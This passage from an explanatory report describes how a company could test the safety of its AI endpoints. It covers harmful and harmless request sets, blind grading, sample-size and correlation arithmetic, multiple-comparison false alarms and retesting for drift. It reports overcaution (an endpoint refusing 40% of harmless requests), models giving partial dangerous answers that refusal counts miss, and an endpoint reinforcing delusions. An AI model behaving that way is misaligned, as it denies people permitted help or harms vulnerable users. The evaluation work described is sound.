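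The host also affected the results because Groq's rate limits caused 24 requests to the larger Llama model to fail, and Zolfaghari gave each failure a safety score of zero. This brought the larger model's average down to 9.70 and led to the study's headline finding that the smaller Llama model was safer. Without the failures, the larger model's average would be 9.70 × 300 / 276 ≈ 10.54, the highest of the three. Zolfaghari reports that leaving out the failures didn't change the main conclusions, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. A failed request gives the parent no advice, so a test should count it separately.

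### How to test a fleet

Tarn could adapt the method that Wang and colleagues used. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and most tools, and repeated each question five times. They also submitted each question to all routes within seconds, so that an update on one day couldn't look like a difference between routes. For Tarn, the procedure would be:

1. Write a fixed set of requests that the company's minimum should block, and a set of harmless requests that resemble them. A request for help writing a threatening letter could go with a request to summarize one.
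2. Place the text where the application places it, whether in a message, a system prompt or an uploaded file, because some filters check only some of these.
3. Send every request through every route several times, with the application's real system prompt and tools.
4. Have people grade the answers without knowing which route produced them. They should distinguish a refusal, a filter's block, a partial answer, a full answer and a technical error.
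5. Compare each route with the company's minimum as well as with the other routes, because all of them could be equally bad.

Without the harmless requests, a route that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Suppose Tarn tests two endpoints with 430 requests of each kind.

| | Frankfurt | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 409 (95%) | 413 (96%) |
| Harmless requests stopped | 13 (3%) | 172 (40%) |

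Virginia looks slightly better on the first row but would be unusable for customers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives a milder example from Meta's Llama models, where needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% between two generations while unsafe output stayed below 0.12%.

Counting only refusals can also hide dangerous answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology questions and found that nine gave partial answers to some requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, which a refusal count misses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put the same models inside different research applications and found that a fall in refusals sometimes came with many more harmful answers and sometimes with none. An application can give a useless answer without refusing, so Tarn needs to record both outcomes.

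### How many requests are enough

Small differences take a lot of requests to detect. Suppose Tarn wants to tell an endpoint that refuses 95% of harmful requests from one that refuses 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the endpoints are equal (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it exists (the power). The standard formula gives the number of requests for each endpoint as

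*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The required sample size depends heavily on how large the difference is.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Requests per endpoint |
|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 99% and 95% | About 280 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |
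| 95% and 93% | About 2,200 |

*Not the Same Protector* used 30 requests per endpoint. With that many, the same method would reliably detect a drop from 95% only if it was to about 70% or lower.

The formula assumes 430 separate requests. Repeating a few requests many times gives less information, because an endpoint that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If each request runs *m* times and the results of those runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* responses are worth about

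*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If Tarn sent 86 requests five times each and the correlation was 0.5, its 430 responses would be worth only about 143. It would do better to write more requests and run each one fewer times. Sending the same requests to both endpoints partly makes up for this, because Tarn can compare the results request by request.

An endpoint that stops all of 300 independent harmful requests could still have a true failure rate close to 1%, because an endpoint with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of stopping them all. After *n* successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so Tarn would need about 3,000 successes to lower the limit to 0.1%. If 20 of Tarn's 10,000 daily requests are harmful, a 1% failure rate would let one through about every five days.

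Sending 430 harmful requests to each of Tarn's 360 configurations would take 154,800 requests, and testing harmless ones too would double the total. This is feasible through an API but slow through an app. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace 430 requests would take nearly nine hours. Tarn could group configurations with the same model, host, filter and system prompt, test one from each group fully, and send the others a shorter set of requests to catch gross failures such as a missing filter.

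Testing many endpoints also produces false alarms. If Tarn compared 359 endpoints with one reference endpoint at the 5% significance level and all of them were equally safe, about 18 would still look different by chance. Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically in their 63 comparisons of individual models and tests. Tarn could also retest the flagged endpoints with new requests, which would leave about one of the 18 false alarms.

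Tarn should tell its providers about the tests before starting, because hundreds of harmful requests could trigger their abuse monitoring and get an account suspended. Some app terms also restrict automated use.

### When to test again

Tarn should repeat the tests whenever somebody changes a model, system prompt, guardrail, gateway version or host. It should also run them on a regular schedule to catch changes that suppliers don't announce. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API endpoint with another researcher's from mid-August. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as protective ones. By October, the protective behaviours were far more common, although the endpoint's name hadn't changed.

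Other endpoints are more stable. Fang and colleagues repeated their factual questions on 16 models and found no significant change in the first seven weeks, but two models had drifted by the ninth week. A short weekly test and a full test every two months would be a reasonable start. Tarn should keep most of the requests the same so it can compare results over time, and add some new ones each time in case a team has tuned its filter to the old set.
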